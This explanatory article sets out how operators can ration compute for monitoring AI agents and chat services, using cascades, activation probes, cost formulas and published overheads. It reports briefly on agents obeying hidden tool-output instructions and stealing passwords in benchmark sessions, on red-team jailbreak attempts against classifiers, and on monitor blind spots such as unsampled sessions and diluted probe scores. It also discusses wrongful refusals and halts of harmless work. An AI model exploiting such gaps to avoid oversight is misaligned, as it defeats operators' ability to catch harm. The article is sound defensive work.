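# How to ration safety monitoring of AI systems when a check costs as much as generation

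## What monitoring an AI system involves and what gets cut when compute runs short

Monitoring an AI system means examining what it does while people are using it, so that its operator can notice mistakes, misuse and unauthorised actions and step in. The operator is whoever runs the system, such as a company that sells access to a model or one that has a model working on its own code. A large service produces far more text in a day than any staff could read, so other AI models do most of the reading. Using a language model as the monitor is now common, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

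A strong model that closely reads a piece of work can use about as much compute (processor time on expensive chips) as the model that produced it. Checking everything this way would roughly double the compute needed to run the service. Operators therefore have to decide which work to check thoroughly, which to check quickly and which to leave unchecked.

### How a model produces a session

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model processes all the text so far and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A thousand-token answer takes a thousand rounds, so generating a longer answer takes more compute.

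Many deployed systems are agents. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent as essentially a language model run in a loop. At each step the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, which is a request to another program to search the web, run code or send an email. The program's output becomes part of the conversation, and the next step begins. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a customer's payment failed. The model writes a query to the payments database, receives a record, writes a second query, and after perhaps a dozen steps emails the customer. Everything from the first instruction to the last action makes up one session, which is the unit an operator either checks or leaves unchecked.

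Sessions vary widely in length. A quick question may take a few hundred tokens. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) describe an investigation by the independent evaluator METR into a security incident that left about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to read the evidence.

A session may include a chain of thought, which is reasoning that the model writes before it acts. People first obtained such text by prompting ordinary models to think out loud. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes these models from newer reasoning models, which developers explicitly train to reason at length before they act or answer. An ordinary model's written reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output, so it deserves only limited trust. In a reasoning model,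 the written steps can be a working part of the computation that leads to the action.

### What a monitor reads and what it returns

A monitor is a separate system that reads a session and scores how likely it is to be harmful. It can use the messages between user and model, the tool calls and their results, the model's written reasoning, or the model's internal activity (the numbers the network computes to produce each token).

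Written reasoning is often the most informative readable record. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. This advantage may not last. Pre-release tests of new models by Taylor and colleagues indicate that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

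An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model generates, using almost no extra compute. *The Agent Knew* (2026) reports that a probe added about one part in a hundred million to the agent's compute, while a language-model monitor used at least four times as much compute as the agent's own turn. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes probes as a practical and deployed part of the defences around leading models.

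A monitor's accuracy depends as much on what it is asked to judge as on the material it sees. Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor configurations. One measure was the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful session above a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. In one group of sessions, the agent obeyed a harmful instruction hidden in a tool's output as if the user had given it. On these sessions, monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.99, while those that judged the content of the conversation reached 0.52.

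In the same work, a monitor's designer can set how much of the session it reads, how often it checks, and how it turns what it reads into a score. The score runs from 1 to 10 and is the average of several readings. The operator picks a threshold, and any session whose score reaches it is flagged.

Two numbers describe how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of harmful sessions it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a session raises both, so recall means little without the false-positive rate. Recall also covers only the sessions the monitor reads. A monitor with 90% recall that reads a random tenth of a service's sessions will catch about 9% of the harmful ones.

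Coverage, here a tenth, is the share of sessions that receive a given check over a given period. A coverage figure is meaningless without the check's name, because an operator can truthfully report 100% coverage by an activation probe and 2% by a strong model on the same day.

### What happens after a flag

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) names two kinds of response to a detection, automated safeguards and human review. An automated safeguard may block a message or end the session. Human review is slower, and operators usually run further automated checks before it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) outlines a sequence of activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Escalation means passing a session to a monitor that uses more compute, or to a person. Each stage can also drop a case.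 *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, criticises Anthropic for publishing how often its monitors flag staged attacks but not how many of those flags pass the later filters and reach a reviewer.

How a flag can be used depends on when it is raised. A blocking check must finish before the action or answer goes through. An after-the-fact check reviews an action that has already happened. GovAI calls this offline monitoring and says it is how AI companies watch the agents they use internally. In one session built by Pramod and colleagues, an agent drafts an email designed to steal passwords at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It collects the passwords that come back, logs in, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 25 could have stopped the theft, but by message 71 a flag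 can only start an investigation.

A monitor may have very little time to intervene. In the sessions studied that had a hidden instruction, the median gap between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completed act was two messages. The median was ten when a user had instead split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps.

Late detection is still useful because it can limit the damage and lead to a fix. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes an agent inside Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. A check with a day's delay would have left the data exposed for a day. But blocking an action until it has been checked makes the user or the agent wait. In *The Agent Knew*, a monitor call took 33 seconds, longer than the agent's own turn.

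### Five ways to spend less

From here on, a full check means having a strong model read a whole session. An operator who lacks the compute to do this for every session can cut back in five ways, and heavy traffic makes all of them more tempting.

The first option is to run a monitor that uses little compute on every session and use its results to decide which sessions a better monitor checks in full. Srikumar and Nguyen credit this design with cutting the compute overhead of Anthropic's classifiers, which look for policy violations in model outputs, from 23% to about 1%. The operator misses any harmful session that the first monitor fails to flag, because the better monitor never receives it.

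An operator can also run full checks on a random audit sample, which consists of sessions chosen by chance, regardless of the low-compute screen's result. Network security teams have long done something similar, for example by logging one data packet in a thousand. Sampling misses most of the harmful sessions, in proportion to the share of traffic left out.

Shortening a check means giving the monitor less than the whole session, such as the last few steps, a summary, or the actions without the reasoning. The check then misses any harm in the omitted part, and any harm that shows only when the steps are read together.

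An operator can postpone a check until chips are idle. The monitor still reads the whole session, but too late for the operator to stop the action.

Finally, the operator can skip checks for a whole class of sessions. This can be sensible, since some agents need less watching than others. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that an agent that summarises meeting notes needs less than one that runs compliance checks on loan applications, but they also complain that engineering budgets rather than risk now drive most such decisions. Skipping a class gives up all evidence about it, including whether it was as safe as the operator assumed, whereas random sampling gives every session some chance of a check.

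Most operators will combine several of these and then have to decide how to divide a limited number of full checks. AI control, a field of research that plans for models that may work against their operators, treats the number of reviews an operator can run as a fixed budget. The same approach suits ordinary misuse and error, and it lets operators easily compare choices by counting the harmful sessions each one catches on the same budget.

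### A service with a million sessions a day

An invented service with round numbers is enough to do the counting.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Sessions per day | 1,000,000 |
| Sessions in the eight peak hours | 600,000 |
| Sessions in the other sixteen hours | 400,000 |
| Harmful sessions per day | 10 |
| Cost of generating a session | 1 unit |
| Cost of a full check | 1 unit |
| Monitoring budget per day | 100,000 units |
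| Recall of a full check | 90% |
| False-positive rate of a full check | 1% |

The monitoring overhead, which is the compute used for monitoring divided by the compute used for the work being monitored, is 10%. For simplicity, the example assumes that all sessions take the same amount of compute. Real checks can take much less compute than the work they cover, or several times more. The example also fixes the number of harmful sessions at ten so that every way of allocating the budget can be compared against a known answer. A real operator would not know this number.

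The simplest plan is to spend the whole budget on a random tenth of the sessions. On average one of the ten harmful sessions falls into the sample, and the full check flags it nine times in ten:

10 harmful sessions × 10% coverage × 90% recall = 0.9 caught per day.

The sample also holds about 99,999 harmless sessions, and the check wrongly flags 1% of them:

999,990 harmless sessions × 10% coverage × 1% false-positive rate ≈ 1,000 false alarms per day.

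So the operator catches an average of 0.9 harmful sessions a day and misses more than nine. The number caught also varies by chance from day to day. Each harmful session has a 9% chance of being both drawn and flagged, so the chance of missing all ten is 0.91 to the tenth power, or about 39%. When that happens, the operator can't tell the day from one with no harmful sessions.

People then have to review the flags, and only about one in 1,100 points to a harmful session. If each review took ten minutes, a day's flags would take 167 hours, or about twenty full-time shifts, and reveal about one harmful session. The reviewers probably wouldn't stay alert. Srikumar and Nguyen note that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the ones that matter.

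The result is poor because harmful sessions are rare, not because the monitor is bad. For each harmful session, the service handles 99,999 harmless ones, so even a 1% error rate on the harmless sessions produces far more false alarms than catches. If there were 10,000 harmful sessions a day instead of ten, checking the same random tenth would yield 900 catches and 990 false alarms, and nearly half the flags would be right.

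Benchmarks can hide this, because their designers need enough harmful cases to measure anything. The main set of split-up tasks in Pramod and colleagues has 582 harmful sessions and 583 harmless ones. They acknowledge that real traffic has a different mix, and they report recall at a false-positive rate below 10% instead of a common accuracy score that depends on the mix. Even that limit is loose for a large service. At a rate of 10%, checking the random tenth in the example would raise 10,000 false alarms a day.

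More money helps only in part. Ten times the budget would pay for a full check of every session and catch nine harmful ones a day, but monitoring would then cost as much as generation and raise 10,000 false alarms a day. Only one flag in 1,100 would be correct, the same rate as before. A better monitor would add even fewer detections, since at the current budget perfect recall would raise the number of harmful sessions caught from 0.9 to 1.0 a day.

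The budget is large relative to the harm. It pays for 100,000 full checks, and there are only ten harmful sessions to find. If the sessions to check are drawn at random, they include one of the ten on average. If they included all ten, the same budget would catch nine a day, with the same thousand or so false alarms.

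## Working out what a check costs

The budget of 100,000 full checks a day assumes that a full check costs one unit, the same as generating the session. An operator can replace that assumption with a measured cost, which depends on how much the monitor reads, how often it reads it, how much it writes, and the burden its mistakes place on other people.

### The cost formula

A monitor built on a language model spends most of its compute on the text it reads and the text it writes. Pramod and colleagues give the cost of checking one session as follows:

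cost = (input price × tokens read) + (output price × tokens written × number of samples)

Both token counts are totals over every point in the session where the monitor runs. The number of samples is how many scores go into each average. Pramod and colleagues took five samples from models on their own hardware and one from models they rented. The formula includes the cost of reading the input only once because several samples can share one pass over the text. If a provider returns only one answer per request, the operator pays for the input again with every sample.

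The prices of input and output tokens vary about tenfold between small and large models. Output normally costs more than input because a chip can process input tokens together, but has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each token it writes. Operators who rent models can use list prices. Those who own their chips should use chip time, since a provider's prices include its profit.

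### Why long sessions cost so much to check

An after-the-fact check can read a session once, after it ends, but a blocking check has to run at every step. Judging step 30 often requires knowing what happened in steps 1 to 29, so many monitors re-read the session from the start each time.

A session of 50 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens, contains 100,000 tokens. A monitor that re-reads the whole session so far at every step reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last, for a total of 2,550,000. In general, *n* steps of *m* tokens require reading *m* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, so the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Doubling the session to 100 steps raises the total to 10,100,000 tokens, about four times as many.

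Caching makes this much cheaper. The software running the model can store intermediate results for text it has already processed, and providers pass on part of the saving by charging less for repeated text. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, the 100,000 new tokens still cost full price and the 2,450,000 repeated tokens cost as much as 245,000 new ones, so the total is equivalent to 345,000 new tokens.

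The discount reduces the squared term but doesn't remove it. Beyond 21 steps, re-reading costs more than reading new text, and at 100 steps the monitor's total cost is equivalent to 1,190,000 tokens. Running it at every fifth step would cut the 50-step cost to 145,000, but a harmful act can be over within two messages.

The step-by-step monitor in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used 3,600 to 4,700 tokens per step, and about 90% of its tokens were input. Session length accounted for most of the total. But if a written token costs five times as much as a read one, the 10% of tokens that the monitor wrote would make up over a third of its bill.

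Monitors that examine a model's internal activity can have the same problem. The monitor in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) makes its own pass over the conversation at each step, so it needs more compute as the conversation grows. An activation probe avoids this only when it runs inside the system generating the session, which already computes the activations the probe needs. An outside auditor without that access would have to run the extra pass.

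### Does a check cost as much as generation?

The agent also reads the conversation so far at every step, so its reading bill for the 50-step session is about 345,000 tokens too. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports that the final answer is a small fraction of all the tokens coding agents use. If the agent writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each step and tools return the rest, it writes 25,000 tokens over the session. At five times the input price, those cost as much as 125,000 input tokens, which brings the cost of generating the session to about 470,000 input tokens.

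A monitor of the same size and price could cost far less than that or far more:

| How the monitor works | Cost in input tokens | Share of generation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reads once at the end, writes 1,000 tokens | 105,000 | 22% |
| Re-reads at every step, writes a 20-token score | 350,000 | 74% |
| Re-reads at every step, writes 500 tokens of reasoning | 470,000 | 100% |
| The same, with five samples per step | 970,000 | 206% |
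| One sample per step, with no discount for repeated text | 2,675,000 | 569% |

The third monitor costs as much as the agent because it reads the same text on the same schedule and writes the same amount. So it is reasonable to assume that a check costs as much as generation when a strong monitor follows a session as it happens and reasons about every step. That assumption overestimates the cost of reading the session once afterwards.

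When an agent's turns are short, checking a turn can take more compute than generating it. In *The Agent Knew*, a monitor that read the agent's reasoning used between 4 and 64 times as much compute as the agent's turn, even with caching. The monitor's own compute hardly changed, at 1.1 to 1.3 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per action. Almost all of the spread came from the four agents, whose compute per turn varied by a factor of about nineteen. An operator who switches to an agent that uses less compute and keeps the same monitor will see the overhead rise relative to the agent's compute.

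Long written reasoning is the easiest of these costs to question. Pramod and colleagues compared four monitoring prompts with versions that asked the monitor to reason step by step before scoring. On Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning made the output 38 to 113 times as long, in one case raising it from 156 tokens per session to 17,577. With all four prompts, the monitor became slightly worse at ranking harmful sessions above harmless ones. On Gemma 4, the output became 49 to 80 times as long, and the ranking score improved by 0.013 to 0.036, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both are mid-sized models judging synthetic sessions, and a stronger model looking for subtler harm may gain more, so an operator should measure the gain before paying for the extra output.

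In the million-session service, if one reading at the end were enough to keep 90% recall, the same budget would cover about 448,000 checks and catch four harmful sessions a day instead of 0.9. If each check used four units, the budget would cover 2.5% of sessions and catch about one harmful session every four or five days. The example assumes one unit per check, which suits a careful check of agent work.

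### What the published overheads count

The monitoring overheads that AI companies have published are all well below 100%, but they measure different things.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that adding classifiers to a model raised its compute cost by 23.7%. The classifiers check users' prompts and the model's answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an increase of about 1% for the successor system, which screens with a probe first. That figure was calculated for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, a large model, and the same classifiers would add a larger percentage to the cost of a smaller one.

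The two-stage design accounts for only part of that fall. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets the compute of its version of the older system at 100. On that scale, a single classifier that read prompts and answers together used 150, a first two-stage system used 27.8 and the final one used 3.5. The step from 150 to 27.8 is a factor of 5.4, and updating the larger classifier and running it more efficiently gave a factor of three. If the 100 corresponds to the original 23.7%, the final system's overhead is 0.8%, which agrees with the published 1%.

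OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, where inference means running a model rather than updating it. The monitoring covers training and evaluations in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools, and all tool use by its Astra model. The estimate includes both the probes and the automated investigators behind them. OpenAI says the cost varies substantially between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors. If that share were a quarter, monitoring would add 5% to the company's total inference compute.

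The 1% and 20% figures are for different monitoring tasks, so they don't show that one company's monitoring is twenty times as efficient as the other's. Anthropic's classifiers look for a narrow set of topics, mostly within an exchange of messages, and a small model can learn to recognise them from examples. OpenAI's investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A command that is routine in one session can be a breach in another, so the investigators have to examine the tool calls, the reasoning and the whole sequence of activity.

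The cost of monitoring a coding agent depends heavily on how the check is designed. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) presents a monitor that intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, delete it or contact a server. On harmless tasks, the monitor raised the cost of language-model use by 38%, compared with 364% for a rival monitor. An average task involved about 28,000 system calls. Fixed rules and stored decisions settled all but eight, which a language model judged. Sending every call to the model would have cost about $13 per task, more than a thousand times what the agent itself cost.

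These overheads indicate what a whole monitoring system can cost, but none of them is the cost of a full check on every session. An operator still needs the formula to work out the cost of each expensive check within the system.

### Delay and batching

A blocking check also adds delay. Joos and Pradel's monitor lengthened the average harmless task from 60 to 108 seconds, and the rival system lengthened it by 356%. Sending every system call to the language model, one after another, would have taken 25.5 hours per task. Joos and Pradel consider the measured delay acceptable for agents that work with little or no supervision, but it would probably be too long for a customer waiting in a chat window.

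The rival monitor's results show why an operator might still choose blocking. It judged each event after it happened and then killed the program responsible. By then, 24 of 340 staged attacks had done their full damage and another 37 had partly succeeded.

Faster checks also cost more. A graphics processor (GPU) is most efficient when it generates answers to many requests together, which engineers call batching, but each request then waits longer for its next token. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured this trade-off on an Nvidia B300 GPU running a small model of the size often used to screen a larger model's traffic. They work for a start-up that is designing a competing chip, but these figures are for the GPU as sold.

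| Requests served together | Wait per token | Energy per token | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 ms | 994 mJ | 445 |
| 4 | 2.95 ms | 459 mJ | 1,284 |
| 16 | 6.35 ms | 347 mJ | 2,346 |

A monitor that writes 500 tokens before its verdict would need about 1.1 seconds when run alone and 3.2 seconds in a batch of sixteen, not counting the time to read the session. But the batch produces five times as many tokens per GPU-hour, so a check uses more GPU time when an agent is waiting for the answer than when it can wait in a queue. Serving four requests together is a sensible compromise on this GPU, since it uses less than half the energy per token and takes only 37% longer than serving one at a time.

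### False alarms and halted work

Every false alarm that reaches a person takes up paid time. At the example's 1% false-positive rate and ten minutes per review, each full check adds an average of six seconds of review, which costs ten cents at $60 an hour. If reading costs $3 per million tokens, ten cents pays for about 33,000 tokens. For sessions much shorter than that, the reviewers cost more than the monitor. For very long sessions, the monitor costs more. METR's investigation of 1,300 transcripts cost about $300 in AI use per transcript.

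When checks become cheaper, the main constraint can shift from computing power to reviewers' time. At the lower price, the budget could buy 448,000 checks a day, but these would raise about 4,500 false alarms, which would take about 750 hours to review. An operator with twenty reviewers could not use the extra checks without a monitor that raises fewer false alarms. Pramod and colleagues therefore base the acceptable false-positive rate on review capacity.

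Benchmarks can understate that rate. The harmless sessions in a test are usually ordinary work, while real traffic also contains harmful requests that the agent refuses. Pramod and colleagues built sessions in which the agent refused at the first point where it would have done something harmful. They set each monitor to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless sessions, but monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28 to 48% of the refusals on most models, usually because of preparatory steps the agent took before refusing. Flagging these sessions prevents no harm but uses up reviews. An operator may want to know about the users behind them, but should budget for those reviews separately.

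Asking a person to approve suspicious actions has a similar cost. One arrangement in *The Agent Knew* produced between 0.015 and 0.51 approval requests per legitimate session, depending on the agent. A second model could answer three quarters of these requests and pass the rest to a person. At the Gemma 4 agent's rate of 0.12 requests per session, a million legitimate sessions a day would still leave people with about 30,000 decisions a day. Ordinary traffic should produce fewer requests, because every task in that experiment depended on a question of permission.

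When a blocking check wrongly stops a session, the user also loses work. This risk can grow with each check, because good work has to pass all of them. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that saves compute by stopping agents that are likely to fail. Two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs pass 98% together if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. The same arithmetic applies to safety checks. With 50 independent checks in a session, a false-stop rate of 0.1% per check would halt almost 5% of harmless sessions, and a rate of 1% would halt about 39%.

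The harm a false alarm does depends on what the monitor does next. Joos and Pradel's monitor wrongly denied something in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of the calls failed, because the monitor refuses a single system call and most programs can carry on without it. The rival monitor made mistakes in only 2.48% of calls, but each mistake ended the tool call because the monitor terminated the whole program. The agents usually recovered by trying again. A third system refused 72% of harmless tool calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 71% to 1%.

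For a chat service, the equivalent loss is a refused question. Anthropic's first classifiers raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, although the increase was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Their successor flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on live traffic. At a million queries a day, these rates would mean 500 refusals instead of 3,800.

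### A costing procedure

An operator can price a check with a few hundred recorded sessions and some trial runs.

1. Draw a random sample of recent sessions. For each one, record the number of steps, the tokens the agent read and wrote, and how much of the reading was repeated text. Keep the longest sessions in the sample. If nine sessions have 5 steps and a tenth has 50, a monitor that re-reads everything at full price uses 282,000 tokens per session on average, but a calculation based on the average length gives only about 100,000.

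2. Decide what the monitor reads, at which steps it runs, how many samples it takes and whether it reasons before scoring. Then run it on the sample and use the token counts from the logs. The length of a model's reasoning is hard to guess in advance.

3. Put the counts into the formula, add up the cost over the whole sample and divide by the cost of generating the same sessions. Write down what the resulting percentage covers, since 20% of monitored compute and 20% of all compute are very different bills.

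4. Repeat the calculation for blocking and after-the-fact checks, using the batch size each would have in practice. Time the blocking checks during the busiest hours, and record the slowest ones as well as the average.

5. Have people review the flags from the trial. Multiply the false-positive rate by the minutes per review and by the reviewers' hourly cost, and add the result to the compute cost of each check. If the total number of flags exceeds what the reviewers can handle, raise the threshold or run fewer checks.

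6. Let the blocking version run on harmless sessions from start to finish and count how many it halts. By Ruan and colleagues' calculation, an operator needs at least 299 such sessions without a single wrongful halt to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1%. Showing that it is no higher than 0.1% takes about 3,000.

7. Measure again whenever the agent, the monitor or the typical length of a session changes. If sessions double in length, a check that re-reads at every step can cost up to four times as much, and a budget that covered a tenth of sessions will then cover a fortieth.

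## Screening every session cheaply and escalating a few

Random selection wastes most of the example's 100,000 full checks on sessions that nobody had reason to suspect. A monitor too weak to make final decisions can still select more suspicious sessions for those checks. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

The weaker monitor, or screen, runs on each session, usually while the session is in progress, and produces a score. If the score stays below the operator's threshold, the session continues and no other monitor checks it. If the score reaches the threshold, the session goes to a full check, which decides whether to raise a flag. The screen can therefore make many mistakes on harmless sessions. Escalating 5% of them only uses extra compute, though blocking that many would ruin most services.

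The average cost per session is:

cost = screen cost + (share escalated × full-check cost)

Suppose the example's operator has an activation probe that costs 0.001 units per session. The operator sets the threshold so that the probe escalates 5% of all sessions and 80% of the harmful ones. Screening a million sessions costs 1,000 units and the 50,000 full checks cost 50,000, for a total of 51,000. Eight of the ten harmful sessions reach the full check, which flags 90% of them:

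10 harmful sessions × 80% × 90% = 7.2 caught per day.

The cascade catches 72% of the harmful sessions using about half the budget, compared with 9% for random checks using the full budget. If the full check wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions it reads, reviewers get about 500 false alarms a day, half as many as with random checks. One flag in 70 is for a harmful session, up from one in 1,100.

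Harmful sessions make up one in 100,000 of all sessions but one in 6,250 of escalated sessions, a rate sixteen times as high. This factor equals the screen's recall divided by the share of sessions it escalates, here 80% divided by 5%. A screen that chose at random would have a factor of one. An operator can use the factor to compare screens without knowing how many harmful sessions the service has.

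A cascade's recall is the screen's recall multiplied by the full check's recall on the harmful sessions the screen escalates. Those sessions may be easier or harder for the full check than the rest, so the operator has to measure its recall on them specifically. In the example, the full check misses one harmful session in ten. If the probe also misses that session, the full check catches all eight it receives, and the cascade's recall is 80%. If the probe escalates it, the cascade catches only seven, and its recall is 70%. The 72% figure assumes that the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated.

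Even with a perfect full check, the cascade can't catch more than 80% of harmful sessions, because the screen fails to escalate two of them a day. Perfecting the screen would catch 1.8 more harmful sessions a day, compared with 0.8 more from perfecting the full check.

The estimate of 500 false alarms is less certain. A stronger model may well flag the same harmless sessions that a probe flags, such as legitimate security work. If the full check in the example ran on all traffic, it would wrongly flag about 10,000 sessions a day. If the probe escalated all of these, reviewers would still face 10,000 false alarms, and the cascade would save compute but none of their time. An operator should therefore also measure the full check's false-positive rate on escalated sessions.

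A cascade also reduces the total delay from blocking checks. If a full check takes 33 seconds, as it did for one monitor in *The Agent Knew*, only 50,000 of the 1 million daily sessions wait for it.

### How developers train an activation probe

At each layer, or stage of its computation, a language model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers that reflect both the token and its context. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm.

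Developers train the probe on conversations that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. They run the language model on these conversations and save its activations. Then they adjust the probe's weights, without changing the language model, until the probe's probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

Training the probe is difficult partly because each label covers a whole conversation, while the probe has to score every token as it appears. If two conversations have the same harmless opening but one later turns harmful, ordinary training would label the opening harmful in one case and harmless in the other. The probe would then learn to give the opening a 50% probability of being harmful.

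Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight in training to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so the shared opening has little influence. Training heavily penalizes a confident alarm in a harmless conversation, which suits a monitor that can stop an answer with a single alarm. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger the probe. Each technique improved the probe on its own, and using both worked best.

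Their probe read all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which hired testers had tried to get help with weapons. When every classifier was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attempts got past the probe. It did better than the smaller of two language-model classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason to let a stronger model decide those cases.

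Long inputs make probes less reliable. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks did not carry over well to long prompts. The simplest kind of probe averages its scores over all tokens, which dilutes a brief harmful passage. If 200 harmful tokens each score 1 and all others score 0, the average is 0.2 in a 1,000-token prompt but 0.002 in a 100,000-token one.

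Kramár and colleagues use the highest score in the text instead of the average. One version computes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so the 200 harmful tokens count as much in a long prompt as in a short one. They found that training on long prompts gave similar results but raised training costs more than tenfold.

Taking the maximum also has a drawback, because a longer text has more chances to produce a false spike. Suppose each separate run of ten tokens has a one in 100,000 chance of setting off the probe by mistake. A harmless 1,000-token session then has a 0.1% chance of escalation, and a harmless 100,000-token session has an almost 10% chance. If session lengths vary widely, an operator may need different thresholds for short and long sessions.

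### Why a probe costs almost nothing

Since the model has already computed its activations, the only extra work is to multiply them by the probe's weights and add them up, which takes two operations per number. For a probe that reads all 46 layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues calculate:

2 × 46 layers × 4,096 numbers per layer ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

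At two operations per parameter, a separate monitor with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) needs about 8 billion operations per token, 21,000 times as many as the probe. Gemma 3 27B needs about 54 billion, so the probe adds less than a thousandth of 1% to the computation used for generation. The example's allowance of 0.001 units for the probe is over a hundred times higher, which leaves room for moving and storing the activations.

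Most of the work a probe requires happens before it runs. Its weights fit one model's activations, so developers must retrain it when they replace that model. They may also have to train several copies. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe's quality depended heavily on its random starting weights, especially for more complex designs, so they trained many copies and chose the ones that did best on separate data.

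### What Anthropic's classifiers gained from a cascade

The best-documented cascade is the one Cunningham and colleagues built for Anthropic's weapons classifiers. They turned to a cascade because their new classifier, which read each answer alongside its prompt, used 50% more compute than separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Reading the two together roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses.

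They then put a smaller classifier in front, at about a third of the larger one's cost. It read everything and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier costs one unit per exchange, the average cost is:

1/3 + (10% × 1) = 0.433 units.

The first stage accounts for 0.333 of the 0.433 units, or 77%, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. By this calculation, the cascade uses 2.3 times less compute than running the larger classifier on everything. Dividing the full 5.4-fold saving by the threefold gain from a more efficient large classifier gives a 1.8-fold saving for the cascade, somewhat less than the 2.3 calculated from the rounded figures.

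Because the first stage accounted for most of the cost, halving the escalated share from 10% to 5% would have cut the total by only 12%. Cunningham and colleagues instead replaced the small classifier with a probe, which escalated about 5.5% of exchanges in a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the probe costs practically nothing, the average cost falls from 0.433 to 0.055 units, a factor of 7.9. This matches the eightfold saving they report and brings the total saving over the single classifier to about fortyfold.

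The earlier design would have exceeded the example operator's monitoring budget before running any full checks. A screen that used a third of a unit per session would consume 333,000 units a day, more than three times that budget.

The final system also uses the probe's score after escalation, adding 55% of it to 45% of the larger classifier's score and comparing the total with a threshold. The probe's and the larger classifier's rankings of the test exchanges were less similar than those of the two language-model classifiers, so each score added information the other lacked. Averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone.

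The system ran in the background during the trial. Its flag rate was 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges were flagged. Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat it. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative compute | Share of live queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts |
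|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier reading both | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The last system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability, which is weak evidence. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a one in nine chance of producing one or none. The saving in compute is much better established than the gain in security. No tester found an attack on the last system that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the paid programme did find such attacks on the version with two language-model classifiers, but they needed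 substantial effort and used automated tools.

### A cascade with two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a second threshold to avoid more of the expensive checks. Their probe screens prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is very low and treats it as an attack if the score is very high. Only prompts with scores in between go to a language model for a second check.

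This combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash did when it judged every prompt, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms more heavily than missed attacks in that error rate, so an operator with different priorities might prefer other thresholds. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in public versions of Gemini.

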